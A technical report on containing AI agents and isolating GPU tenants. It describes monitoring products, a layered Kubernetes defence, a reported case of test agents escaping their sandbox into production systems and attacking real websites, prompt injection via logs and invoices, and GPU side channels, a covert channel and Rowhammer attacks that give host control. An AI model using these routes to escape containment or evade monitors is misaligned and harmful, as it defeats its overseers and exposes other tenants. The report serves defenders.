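For companies that want a fuller set-up, NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* recommends first giving each user a separate virtual machine with company login, blocked internet access and central logs, then adding OpenShell inside it in a second phase. The design also requires a person to approve every action that changes a system. If the insurer adopted that rule, the claims agent would work much like Allianz's Project Nemo.

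### Sentry

OpenShell's sandbox relies on the host's kernel, so an attacker who takes over the host may be able to switch the sandbox off. In September 2026, NVIDIA therefore introduced Sentry, a reference design (a blueprint combining particular hardware and software) that moves monitoring to its BlueField-4 network processors. Help Net Security reports that in one of NVIDIA's server designs, the BlueField-4 sits on the path between the agent and its model.

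Sentry can inspect an agent's requests and responses, verify its identity and apply access rules to data, tools and services, according to Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries*. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundaries. Because Sentry runs outside the host's operating system, it should keep working even when an agent has escaped its sandbox or an attacker controls the host.

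Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* calls it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted activity, because detection depends on the operator's rules and on whether the monitoring recognises a problem. Sentry can look for unusual behaviour with specialised AI models, which can also be wrong. The article also notes that one company now supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that supervises them.

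Fast quarantine matters most when an attack needs many steps. A fraudulent payment needs only one request, so Sentry would have to block that request instead of forwarding it. But little about a 480-dollar approval from the expected agent to the expected system would look suspicious. Sentry would be more useful if the claims agent started to scan the network or contact other tenants' servers.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers and that the company has given few details of how the containment works. In October, NVIDIA expanded the design into a full architecture: agents run on its Vera processors, their models run on its Rubin systems, and Sentry monitors from BlueField-4. The banks BBVA and Santander are exploring it, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture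 that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026). An insurer that rents ordinary GPU servers can use OpenShell today but would need different hardware for Sentry.

### NVIDIA's test of OpenShell

NVIDIA tested whether an AI reviewer could take over approving policy changes. As Biometric Update reports, challenger agents tried to get write access to a protected code repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two lasting two hours. The reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

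The test illustrates why a second check is worth having, but twelve sessions are very little evidence of how often the system would fail. If an attack succeeded in 22% of sessions on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in twelve sessions (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the data are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from zero to roughly one session in five. This range assumes that future attackers resemble NVIDIA's challenger agents, which had one goal and nine hours in total.

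Only one wrongly approved proposal reached the later check. It was malformed, so it isn't clear that the check would have stopped a well-formed one asking for the same access.

At the reviewer's error rate of 1 in 416, or about 0.24%, a company whose agents made 1,000 equally hostile requests a day would see two or three wrong approvals daily. Honest agents would presumably cause fewer, but the company's safety would still depend on the ceiling behind the reviewer. This is a reason for the insurer to write the ceiling by hand and keep it low.

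### Identity, network and runtime rules together

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) combines most of these checks into a seven-layer framework for agents on Kubernetes. The framework is designed on the assumption that an attacker already controls everything the agent does.

| Layer | Typical rule |
|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent has its own service account and also presents the authority of its user |
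| Authorisation | Kubernetes refuses certain changes whatever the agent's role allows |
| Isolation | Code written by a model runs under gVisor or Kata, with no credentials |
| Network | The agent can reach only the name service, the tool gateway and its model |
| Tools | The gateway checks each call and its arguments |
| Data and secrets | Tool servers hold the credentials and never return them |
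| Detection | A monitor in the kernel stops forbidden actions and raises alerts |

Each layer is meant to stop attacks that the others miss. Suppose an attacker makes an agent write a program that searches for a Kubernetes token. The identity rules keep tokens out of the sandbox where the program runs. If someone has put one there by mistake, the kernel monitor ends any process that tries to open the token's folder. If the program reads the token anyway, the network rules block it from sending the token anywhere.

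Network rules of this kind have to identify outside services by name, because their IP addresses change. Google's and Microsoft's managed Kubernetes platforms support name-based rules as a built-in or paid feature. On Amazon's platform, the operator has to add other software or send all traffic through a proxy.

Podala Narasimha's main example is an agent that manages a cluster and reads a log line in which an attacker has written an instruction to scale a shop's checkout service down to zero copies. An agent with few privileges reads the log and passes a summary to a second agent, which plans the work. If the planner still requests zero copies, the tool gateway rejects the call because of that argument. If the gateway's rules are wrong, Kubernetes should reject the change.

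The sample rule for that last step would miss this attack. It applies only to accounts in the agents' namespace, but in this architecture the request reaches Kubernetes from a tool server in a different namespace. Elsewhere, the paper says such rules should also cover the tool servers' accounts, so the fix is easy, but an operator who copied the sample would have one less layer of defense than expected.

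Podala Narasimha reports no test, though one would have exposed the gap. The evaluation is a table matching threats to layers and four attacks worked through on paper, with no measured success rates, delays or costs. The paper sensibly proposes a later experiment that switches off the upper layers one by one to see whether the next layer stops the attack alone. The insurer could do this with invented claims before letting the agent pay real ones.

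Layers can also fail together. If the same engineer types 5,000 instead of 500 into the rules for both the gateway and the payment system, both will enforce the wrong limit. No layer keeps the claim text from the model, which needs it to do its work, so a model provider outside the platform will receive that text too.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that agents in an internal OpenAI security test had escaped their sandbox and entered Hugging Face's production systems. The sandbox had no internet access of its own, but its network rules allowed connections to one service that did. The agents took control of that service and used its connection, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026). An agent that takes over an allowed destination can therefore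 reach whatever that destination can reach. Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that stolen credentials also helped the agents.

In other incidents, the agents apparently had no barrier to bypass. The Blaze's *Trump said the robot apocalypse is a 'hoax.'* (2026) says that misconfigured test environments gave agents web access they should not have had, and that the agents attacked real websites, mistaking them for simulated ones. It adds that most of the incidents were discovered only weeks or months later because nobody had set up tracking of the agents' behaviour. The article is an opinion piece that promotes OpenShell as an alternative to regulation, so its details need better confirmation. If they are right, trying to open a public website from inside the sandbox before the test began would have helped more than stronger isolation technology.

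NVIDIA says its OpenShell platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents*. Parts of this are plausible, since OpenShell keeps real credentials away from the agent and can block certain kinds of request. But OpenAI's agents were already in a restricted environment. An OpenShell policy that allowed the same service would have left them the same way out, unless the supervisor's rules also blocked the requests they used to take over that service. NVIDIA's twelve sessions tested a different goal, so they don't show whether OpenShell would have stopped the breach.

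OpenAI later paused training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved, while it worked on gaps in its network restrictions. The insurer has fewer connections to examine. For each service that the claims agent may contact, it should check what that service can contact. A document converter that downloads the images linked in an invoice has internet access even if the agent doesn't. The insurer should block those downloads or give the converter its own sandbox.

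## Ways of sharing a GPU and what each one separates

A sandbox around the claims agent doesn't protect the text it sends to its model. The carpet claim ends up in the memory of a GPU that other tenants may also be using. How the operator divides the GPU determines what those tenants could learn or disrupt.

### Why a GPU is harder to divide than a processor

Every program reaches the GPU through the driver, a large body of code that manages memory, schedules work and handles errors for all the tenants on a machine. NVIDIA has published the source code of the driver modules that run in the operating-system kernel. In *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) traced how those modules handle errors and found the logic largely undocumented and spread across several layers of software. Much of the remaining control logic is closed firmware that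 runs on a small processor inside the GPU and that outsiders can't easily check.

Page tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations, which keeps programs out of each other's memory. A GPU typically stores its page tables in its own memory, next to the tenants' data, so a corrupted entry could expose one tenant's data to another. The IOMMU wouldn't catch this, because it only checks the GPU's accesses to the machine's main memory. CPUs also keep page tables in memory, but researchers have studied the kernels that manage those tables for decades.

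Operators still have a financial reason to share GPUs. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* describes small speech models that each occupy an entire GPU while using only a fraction of its memory.

### What "isolation" can mean

Performance isolation means another tenant's heavy load doesn't slow your work. Fault isolation means another tenant's crash doesn't end it. Confidentiality means other tenants can't find out what you are computing. For an insurer processing claims on a shared GPU, a failure of performance isolation can delay a claim decision, a failure of fault isolation can lose one, and a failure of confidentiality can leak a medical detail.

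Product descriptions often fail to distinguish steady performance, protection from other tenants' crashes, and confidentiality. Under the heading "Run Workloads in Parallel, Securely", NVIDIA promises the first two for Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides one GPU into hardware partitions, but neither keeps data confidential. A side channel leaks information through timing or shared hardware, and researchers have demonstrated such leaks between MIG partitions. vCluster, a vendor of Kubernetes software, nevertheless claims that one tenant's partition can't affect another's "through any side channel".

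### Several agents in one inference server

The GPU driver doesn't distinguish between callers in a batch, so the inference server's code has to track which results and memory blocks belong to each caller. A bug in that code could send one caller's data to another, with no hardware barrier to stop it. If the server crashes, every request it was handling fails.

The server also keeps intermediate results for each prompt so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Many servers reuse these results when another prompt begins with the same text. This saves a lot of computation for the claims agent, whose instructions are the same for every claim. But if all tenants share one cache, one tenant can test a guess about how another's prompt begins by sending the guessed text and seeing whether the reply starts unusually fast. Giving each tenant a separate cache prevents this, but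 the server then has to repeat some computation.

### Time-slicing

When several programs use a GPU, it time-slices by default, running one program's kernels for a short turn and then another's. Each program has its own context, which holds its memory, address space and pending work, so its addresses don't map to another program's data.

NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that time-slicing provides no memory or fault isolation, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives a similar warning about memory and compute. The memory warning seems to mean that no program has a reserved share, so one program can fill the GPU's memory and leave none for the others. Faults may be better contained in practice than NVIDIA's warning suggests, since Liu and colleagues built a recovery scheme that relies on time-slicing to confine a program's repeated errors to its own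 context. Operators should still assume there is no fault isolation, because NVIDIA doesn't promise it and so has no duty to preserve it in the next driver.

Under time-slicing, the GPU divides its time equally among programs, not tenants, and NVIDIA sets no limit on how many programs a pod may start. If the insurer runs one program and its neighbour runs nine, the insurer gets a tenth of the GPU's time. The operator may struggle to find out which tenant is responsible, because NVIDIA's monitoring tool can't match its measurements to containers when time-slicing is on.

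### Multi-Process Service

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at once, which helps when each is too small to use the whole GPU. Each program keeps its own address space. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) notes that the programs still compete for the same cache and memory controllers. An operator can cap a program's share of the GPU, but according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, the cap does not reserve any of the GPU for that program.

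The main weakness of MPS is that one program's crash can end all the others. MPS merges all the programs' work into one shared context. When a compute unit hits an illegal instruction, the hardware reports the error without identifying the program that caused it, so the driver shuts down the whole context. Liu and colleagues identified 14 kinds of fatal error that a program could trigger, and 12 of them ended every program on the GPU. A hostile tenant could therefore stop all the other tenants' programs by deliberately triggering one of those 12 errors.

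The damage can also reach other GPUs. In NVIDIA's example, program A runs on GPU 0, program B runs on GPUs 0 and 1, and program C runs only on GPU 1. An error in A ends all three programs.

Liu and colleagues changed the open part of the driver so that a faulty memory access lands on a dummy page, and the driver then stops only the program responsible. This contained every memory error they could trigger. Such errors made up 94% of the faults in an earlier study of 2.1 million hours of H100 GPU time. The other errors go through NVIDIA's closed firmware, so they built a standby copy for those, which restored normal throughput in 355 milliseconds.

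From driver release r610, NVIDIA lets operators give each program exclusive compute units, so the driver can work out whose program failed. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* cautions that this doesn't contain every failure. This method also divides only the compute units, so programs still share the cache.

By default, MPS serves one Linux user at a time, so another user's programs wait until the first user's have finished. A multi-user mode removes the wait by treating all programs as if they belonged to the root user. NVIDIA's *Architecture* tells operators to check that they don't need isolation between users before turning this mode on. MPS is therefore suitable for running several of the insurer's own models together, but not for sharing a GPU between the insurer and a stranger.

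### Virtual GPUs

NVIDIA's virtual GPU (vGPU) software divides a GPU among virtual machines. Each virtual machine loads its own driver and has exclusive use of a fixed portion of GPU memory for as long as its vGPU exists. A manager program on the hypervisor controls the physical GPU. In the ordinary version, the virtual machines take turns using the GPU, and NVIDIA's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs* shows turns of about two milliseconds.

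The operator chooses how to share out the turns:

- Best effort, the default, gives unused time to whoever wants it and guarantees nobody a minimum.
- Equal share divides the time among the virtual machines now running, so each one speeds up when a neighbour stops.
- Fixed share keeps each portion constant. If a GPU has room for three vGPUs of a certain type, each gets a third even when the other two are off.

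Under the first two policies, a tenant can learn something about its neighbours' activity by timing its own work. Fixed share should reduce this leak, but it wastes time on tenants who aren't using their turns.

NVIDIA says time-sliced vGPUs provide strong memory and fault isolation, yet recommends them for "non-strict isolation requirements". Both statements can hold if "strict" refers to cases where steady speed or side channels matter. *PAGE404* (2026), a paper on attacks between GPU tenants, reports that vGPU software doesn't support machines with ARM processors, which leaves a MIG partition inside a container as the strongest way to share a GPU there.

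### Multi-Instance GPU

MIG gives each of up to seven instances its own compute units, memory, cache banks and memory controllers. The instances run in parallel, and according to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, a tenant that overloads its own cache shouldn't slow the others. If an application crashes in one instance, the others keep running, but a hardware failure that requires resetting the whole GPU affects all of them.

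MIG instances aren't completely separate. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) points out that they share the connection to the rest of the machine. It also cites a study that found they share the last-level TLB, a cache of recent address translations. One tenant's activity can therefore change how long another's memory accesses take. Containers on different instances also use the same driver, unless the operator combines MIG with vGPU so that each virtual machine has its own.

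Instances come in a few fixed sizes. On NVIDIA's GB200, an operator can choose two instances of 93 GB, four of 46 GB or seven of 23 GB. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 16 GB, so it fits the smallest instance with room left for prompts. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB, so it takes the whole GPU. Liu and colleagues add that an operator has to clear running jobs off an instance before changing its size.

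Better separation doesn't have to reduce speed. In an NVIDIA test with speech models, each GPU handled about 1.00 requests per second with MIG and 0.76 with time-slicing, which loses time switching between workloads. Operators can time-slice a single MIG instance among several pods, so a tenant who rents an instance should ask whether anyone else uses it.

### A whole GPU or a whole server

With passthrough, the hypervisor assigns an entire GPU to one virtual machine, which runs its own driver and has the GPU's memory and cache to itself. Red Hat recommends this for training and for work under strict compliance rules. The tenant still shares the server's processors, the hypervisor and possibly the links between GPUs. A tenant that rents the whole server shares only the network, the storage and the operator's management system. The insurer would then pay for every GPU in the server, for example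 eight, even on nights when only three claims arrive.

| Arrangement | How work runs | GPU memory and cache | Driver | If one workload crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inference server | In the same batches | All common, kept apart by the server's own code | Common | All requests can fail |
| Time-slicing | In turns | Separate addresses, but a common pool and cache | Common | Often only that program, with no guarantee |
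| MPS | At the same time | Separate addresses, but a common pool and cache | Common | Usually every program on the GPU stops |
| Time-sliced vGPU | In turns | Fixed portion of memory, common cache | Own driver, common manager | The other virtual machines should continue |
| MIG with containers | At the same time | Own memory and cache, common last-level TLB | Common | Other instances continue |
| Passthrough | Sole use | Own | Own | Only that virtual machine stops |
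| Whole server | Sole use | Own | Own | Only that tenant is affected |

### How Kubernetes hands a GPU to a container

In the established method, a program called a device plugin reports each machine's GPUs to Kubernetes as a countable resource, "nvidia.com/gpu". When the insurer's inference server requests one, the scheduler finds a machine with a free GPU, and the kubelet there requests it from the plugin. The container runtime, which starts the container, then makes the GPU's device files and the driver's libraries available inside the container. The server opens those files to send commands to the driver.

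For time-slicing, the operator configures the plugin to report each GPU several times. With four replicas per GPU, a machine with four GPUs offers 16. By default the resource keeps its ordinary name, so the insurer could ask for "one GPU" and receive a quarter of one without noticing. An NVIDIA setting renames the resource "nvidia.com/gpu.shared", and platforms with several tenants should use it. Requesting two replicas doesn't get a tenant more GPU time, because the GPU divides its time among programs, regardless of how many replicas each requested.

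A newer method uses resource claims, which specify the GPU a pod needs and how its containers will share it. In the example from Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service*, two containers share one GPU, and each can use at most half of the GPU's threads and 10 GiB of its memory. The MPS feature is still in alpha and off by default.

Both methods let the container do more than run calculations. The device files give it access to driver code in the host's operating-system kernel, which runs with full privileges. Even a container without administrator rights can send that code complicated requests about memory and scheduling. If the code mishandles one, an attacker could take control of the host and every tenant's credentials on it. Kubernetes can't grant permission to run a model without also granting access to the driver, so any GPU grant is in some sense broader than the workload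 needs.

The claims agent needs no GPU of its own, so its container shouldn't have access to one. An agent that writes and runs its own code is the worst candidate for direct GPU access. If such an agent needs a GPU, the operator can run it in a small virtual machine with GPU passthrough. An attacker who exploits a driver bug then controls that virtual machine's kernel but still has to get past the hypervisor.

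### Links between GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs that exchange data over fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. According to Red Hat, GPUs in one server may by default belong to a single communication network. Assigning one GPU to the insurer and another to a stranger therefore doesn't by itself stop data passing between them, and the operator must also divide the links. On NVIDIA's larger servers, a program called Fabric Manager sets up the switch that connects the GPUs, and NVIDIA requires it to be running before anyone creates a virtual machine with several GPUs.

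The scheduler has to follow the same boundaries. Red Hat describes a server with GPUs 0 to 3 in one linked group and 4 to 7 in another. A scheduler that doesn't account for the groups might give one job GPUs 1 and 5, which can't communicate efficiently, so the job runs very slowly. If the groups belong to different tenants, the job also crosses the boundary between them. Joining the two groups would fix the slowness but remove that boundary.

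Red Hat believes that mismatches like this cause most production failures on shared GPUs, though it gives no figures. It recommends labelling each GPU with its group, requiring jobs to stay within one group, and checking where they ran. Labels can go out of date as a cluster grows, so an unexplained slowdown is worth investigating as a possible isolation failure. Tenants on the same GPU also share its firmware, so a faulty update can cause crashes for all of them.

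### Clearing a GPU for the next tenant

In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw they named LeftoverLocals. Each compute unit in a GPU has a small, fast scratch memory, which some GPUs didn't clear between programs. An attacker's program that ran after a victim's could read the data the victim's program had left there. On one AMD card, a 7-billion-parameter model left about 181 MB of readable data per query, enough to reconstruct the model's reply quite accurately.

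The flaw affected some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not NVIDIA's. Apple fixed it in its then-newer chips, and Qualcomm and Imagination issued patches for at least some products. AMD announced a protective mode that an administrator has to switch on, so an operator with affected AMD cards should check that setting. Separate address spaces aren't enough for confidentiality, because the data leaked through this flaw was never in the memory that those addresses cover.

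Before a GPU passes from the insurer to another tenant, the operator should stop every process that uses it and then clear:

- the GPU's main memory, which holds weights, prompts and cached intermediate results,
- scratch memory, registers and caches inside the GPU,
- buffers in the machine's main memory that carried data to and from the GPU,
- crash dumps, logs and saved training progress on local disks.

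After passthrough, the operator should also reset the GPU and check its firmware, because the previous tenant's driver controlled the device. The operator can test the procedure by filling the GPU's memory with a known pattern as one tenant, handing the GPU over, and searching for the pattern as the next tenant.

None of this happens between two customers of the same inference server. The process keeps running, so the server's own code has to delete one customer's cached prompts before it reuses the space.

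### The claims agent in two arrangements

Suppose the insurer can either send its prompts to an inference server that the platform runs for all tenants, or run its own server in a virtual machine with a vGPU that occupies a whole MIG instance.

| What a neighbour might share | Platform's inference server | Insurer's own server on a MIG instance |
|---|---|---|
| Server process and model weights | Yes | No |
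| Batches | Yes | No |
| Cached prompts | Yes, unless the server separates them | No |
| GPU memory and main cache | Yes | No |
| Driver | Yes | No, but the vGPU manager is common |
| Last-level TLB and link to the machine | Yes | Yes |
| GPU firmware and hypervisor | Yes | Yes |

Another customer on the platform's server can send prompts but can't normally run code on the GPU. With a MIG instance, the neighbour may run any GPU program, which makes the hardware the instances still share easier to probe. The insurer's own server still protects confidentiality better, because an ordinary software bug could expose claims on the platform's server, while a neighbour on another instance would need a hardware leak or a flaw in the layers that separate virtual machines to reach them.

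A small instance may also force the insurer to use a smaller model. If that model follows hidden instructions in invoices more often, the insurer could lose more to fraud than it gains from being isolated from the GPU's other users. The insurer should therefore test the smaller model against such invoices before switching.

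## Experiments that broke GPU isolation

A tenant on another MIG instance can't read the insurer's claims directly, but since 2025 researchers have found several ways around the barriers between tenants on a GPU. Some attacks let one tenant learn roughly what another is doing. Others give the attacker control of the GPU or the whole machine, including every credential on it.

### Leaks between MIG instances

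*PAGE404* (October 2026) reports experiments on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines an ARM processor with a GPU. The GPU can work directly on data in the processor's memory. Hardware counters track how often it reads each region of that memory, and after 256 reads the driver moves the data to the GPU's own, faster memory. The GH200 has only 256 of these counters, and all its MIG instances share them.

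When the counters run out, a new region takes over an old region's counter and the old count is lost. Two cooperating programs in different instances can use this to communicate. The receiver reads one of its pages almost 256 times and pauses. The sender then either reads enough of its own memory to take over the receiver's counter, which sends a 1, or does nothing, which sends a 0. The receiver makes the last few reads and times them, and it records a 0 if the timing shows that the page has moved and a 1 if it has not.

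This covert channel carried 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. A version using two groups of counters reached 15,500 bits per second with an error rate of about 5%. The sending and receiving programs had only ordinary user rights, and each ran in its own container on its own MIG instance.

At 8,500 bits a second, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about 0.03 seconds (256 / 8,500). Roughly four of the bits would arrive wrong, so the programs would have to send the key several times or add an error-correcting code. The channel lets a program that already has a secret send it out of an environment where every other route is blocked, but it doesn't help a neighbour steal a key from a program that isn't cooperating.

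Prompt injection could turn an honest company's agent into such a sender. Suppose a coding agent has its own MIG instance and works in a sandbox with no internet access. A hidden instruction makes it write a GPU program that transmits a customer's file to the attacker's container on the next instance. A file of 5,000 characters is about 40,000 bits and would take around five seconds to send. No gateway or network rule could stop the transfer, because the file would never cross the network. The claims agent couldn't send anything this way, because it has no GPU of its own and no tool for running code.

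A second leak on the GH200 works against a program that isn't cooperating. The containers share a driver, so a neighbour's activity delays the driver when it moves the spy's memory pages. The spy could use these delays to identify which of 20 language models its neighbour was running, with about 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained their classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's. The spy could also recognise programs that ran only on the CPU, with up to 89% accuracy.

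Delays also reveal how much text a model is handling, because longer prompts and replies take longer to process. In a test with 20 prompts, the spy's estimates of the combined length of prompt and reply were off by 4.6 tokens on average. The test used Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, which handled one prompt at a time. Lengths would presumably be much harder to estimate on a busy inference server that batches requests from many agents.

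NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue, saying that the leak is coarse-grained and that tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, the fast link between chips. The researchers replied that their attacks need only competition inside the driver, not a shared link.

The researchers seem right about the link. NVIDIA has a better case that the leaks are coarse, at least for the side channels, which revealed what kind of program was running and for how long but never the text it was working on. *PAGE404* suggests that a spy could also count a victim's memory accesses to within 5%, but that would still not let the spy read a claim. The covert channel can carry any text exactly, so NVIDIA's argument about coarseness does not apply to it.

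The researchers recommend giving each MIG instance its own counters and separating the instances' work inside the driver. Until NVIDIA makes these changes, operators of GH200 machines have no stricter way to divide the GPU.

In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues looked for leaks in the main cache of an H100, a common data-centre GPU. MIG does divide this cache. Ordinary reads and writes in one instance did not measurably affect the other, but memory barriers did. A barrier makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before its later ones begin. When a program in one instance issued barriers, one type of read became slower in the other.

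Few AI programs issue barriers themselves, but the GPU also produces one whenever a program launches a GPU kernel. A spy that keeps timing its own reads can therefore tell when its neighbour launches kernels. Language models launch them in patterns that differ between models, and between reading a prompt and writing a reply. Gu and colleagues could estimate the number of input and output tokens from the length of each phase, and they suggest that these numbers can give clues about the topic. A spy sharing the insurer's GPU might learn which model handles the insurer's claims and that the latest claim was unusually long.

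NVIDIA acknowledged this report too, asked for a three-month embargo and lifted it in October 2025. The finding also casts doubt on NVIDIA's documented claim that its confidential computing mitigates cache attacks. Confidential computing is meant to protect a tenant from the machine's operator as well as from neighbours, and NVIDIA lists MIG instances among the supported set-ups. Gu and colleagues couldn't test that combination because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver for it.

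### Leaks between tenants that take turns

Tenants on a time-sliced virtual GPU take turns running, but each leaves traces that the next can detect. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) showed this on an A10, a GPU that several cloud providers rent out in shares. The attacker controls only its own virtual machine on the same GPU.

The spy fills the TLB, the GPU's cache of address translations, with its own entries, waits for the victim's turn, and then checks which entries are missing. The spy used the pattern of missing entries to identify web pages the victim viewed on a virtual desktop, with up to 91% accuracy. In a second test, the attack let a cheating player detect hidden opponents in Counter-Strike 2. Programs on virtual GPUs used the same memory addresses every time they ran, even with address randomisation switched on,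 which made the patterns easier to recognise.

Neither test involved a language model, so it isn't clear how much a neighbour could learn about claims. NVIDIA lifted its embargo on the work in March 2025 after deciding that the problem was not a bug, but told Jin and colleagues that newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better. This suggests that the A10 is unlikely to get a fix.

In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues describe an attack that gets its information from the GPU's schedule, so even a perfectly divided cache wouldn't stop it. The spy runs an empty loop slightly too long for one turn. The loop can't finish until after the neighbour's turn, so the extra time equals the length of that turn. Any program can take this measurement with NVIDIA's standard timing functions.

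Kim and colleagues tested the attack on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. The spy identified which of 20 image-recognition models a neighbour was training with an average F1 score of 94.4% (F1 combines the rates of missed and mistaken identifications). It also identified which of 200 websites a neighbour was visiting about 93% of the time, and turning on NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service didn't help. Background programs lowered the average F1 score for identifying models to 73.7%, and to 50.2% in the worst case, when the number of programs kept changing. Background programs therefore give a tenant some privacy, but the tenant can't rely on them to be running.

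### Shared prompt caches

A prompt cache shared by all of an inference server's customers can leak parts of their prompts, because a fast reply confirms that an attacker's guess matches cached text. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Chenchen Gu, Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues tested commercial services for this problem by comparing response times for cached and new prompts. They found caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI.

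This attack requires only an ordinary account, with no access to the GPU. The hard part is guessing the text of a prompt. The claims agent starts every prompt with the same instructions, so someone who knew them could add "Claimant: Jane Smith" and test whether the insurer had handled a claim from her that day. Each test also caches the guess, so repeating it soon afterwards can't confirm the result. Still, a name and a type of claim are sensitive, and guessing them is far easier than attacking a GPU. For an insurer on a shared inference server, this seems the most practical leak, so a separate cache for each customer is worth the extra computation.

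### From flipped bits to control of the machine

These leaks only let a spy observe its neighbours, but a Rowhammer attack also lets it alter data that it has no permission to write. Memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program activates one row repeatedly, charge leaks from the adjacent rows, and some of their bits flip before the memory next refreshes them. Modern memory chips monitor for overused rows and refresh the rows next to them early, but attackers can get around this defence by activating decoy rows as well.

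GPUHammer, published in 2025, was the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU. It targeted the RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory that cloud providers also rent out. The attacker flipped bits in the weights of another program's model, which made the model less accurate. NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error correction.

By 2026, three teams had independently used flipped bits to take over the whole computer, according to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) got furthest, with an attack by an ordinary user who can run programs on an A6000 with error correction off.

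The attack targets the page tables, which the GPU keeps in its own memory. The attacker first moves one of its own page tables onto a row with a bit known to flip. After the flip, an entry in that table points to another of the attacker's page tables, so the attacker can edit its own permissions. It can then read and write everything in the GPU's memory.

Lin and colleagues used this access to steal a private key from another program. They recovered the full key in only 44 of 1,000 attempts because it was in GPU memory only briefly. They also copied a language model's weights. In a third test, they changed one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The classifiers didn't crash, and their running time changed by less than 7%.

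To take over the host as well, an attacker has to get past the IOMMU and into the machine's main memory. The other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only with the IOMMU off, which is often the default on Ubuntu.

GPUBreach succeeded even though the IOMMU was on and working correctly. The IOMMU restricts where the GPU can write in main memory but doesn't check the data it writes. It has to allow writes to the buffers that the GPU and its driver use to exchange messages, and the driver didn't check the contents of those buffers. The attacker wrote a false message length, which made the driver copy too much data and overwrite its own records. The attacker then used the damaged records to become root, the user with full control of the machine.

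This flaw is in software, so NVIDIA could fix it by making the driver check the values it receives. Lin and colleagues confirmed it in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. Google paid them a $600 bounty.

### Attacks with error correction on

After GPUBreach, error correction was the main defence left. Many operators don't use it on these cards, because it takes 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out these cards with error correction off by default.

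The A6000 appears to store one byte of checking data for every 16 bytes of ordinary data. This lets the hardware correct one wrong bit in each group and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error elsewhere, so the hardware changes a correct bit and continues with the corrupted data. The early attacks flipped so few bits that two almost never fell in the same group.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same University of Toronto group as GPUBreach, shows how to flip far more bits. Earlier attacks activated the target rows and the decoys about equally often. Repeating requests to the target rows didn't work, because the GPU merges repeated requests into one. GPUThor sends the requests from separate groups of threads, so the GPU doesn't merge them. The researchers also found that the memory's built-in defence acts much less often than earlier attackers assumed,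 so they could hammer for longer between decoys.

| Attack | Bit flips per GB on an A6000, without error correction | Worked with error correction on | Worked with the IOMMU on | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | Not relevant | Damaged a model's weights |
| GeForge | 18 | No | No | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach | 45 | No | Yes | Control of the host |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | No | Control of the host |
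| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Yes, through one three-bit error | Control of the host |

With error correction on, Lin and colleagues hammered four of the A6000's memory banks and produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, plus one three-bit error that it failed to recognise. That error was enough for an attacker to become root on the host with the IOMMU on.

The attacker could also use the detected errors. The GPU is supposed to stop after such an error, but the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop it, and until then the attacker's program can keep using the corrupted page table. Taking over the host took less than one millisecond. This method works only with the IOMMU off, because the more elaborate attack on the driver takes too long. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable positions.

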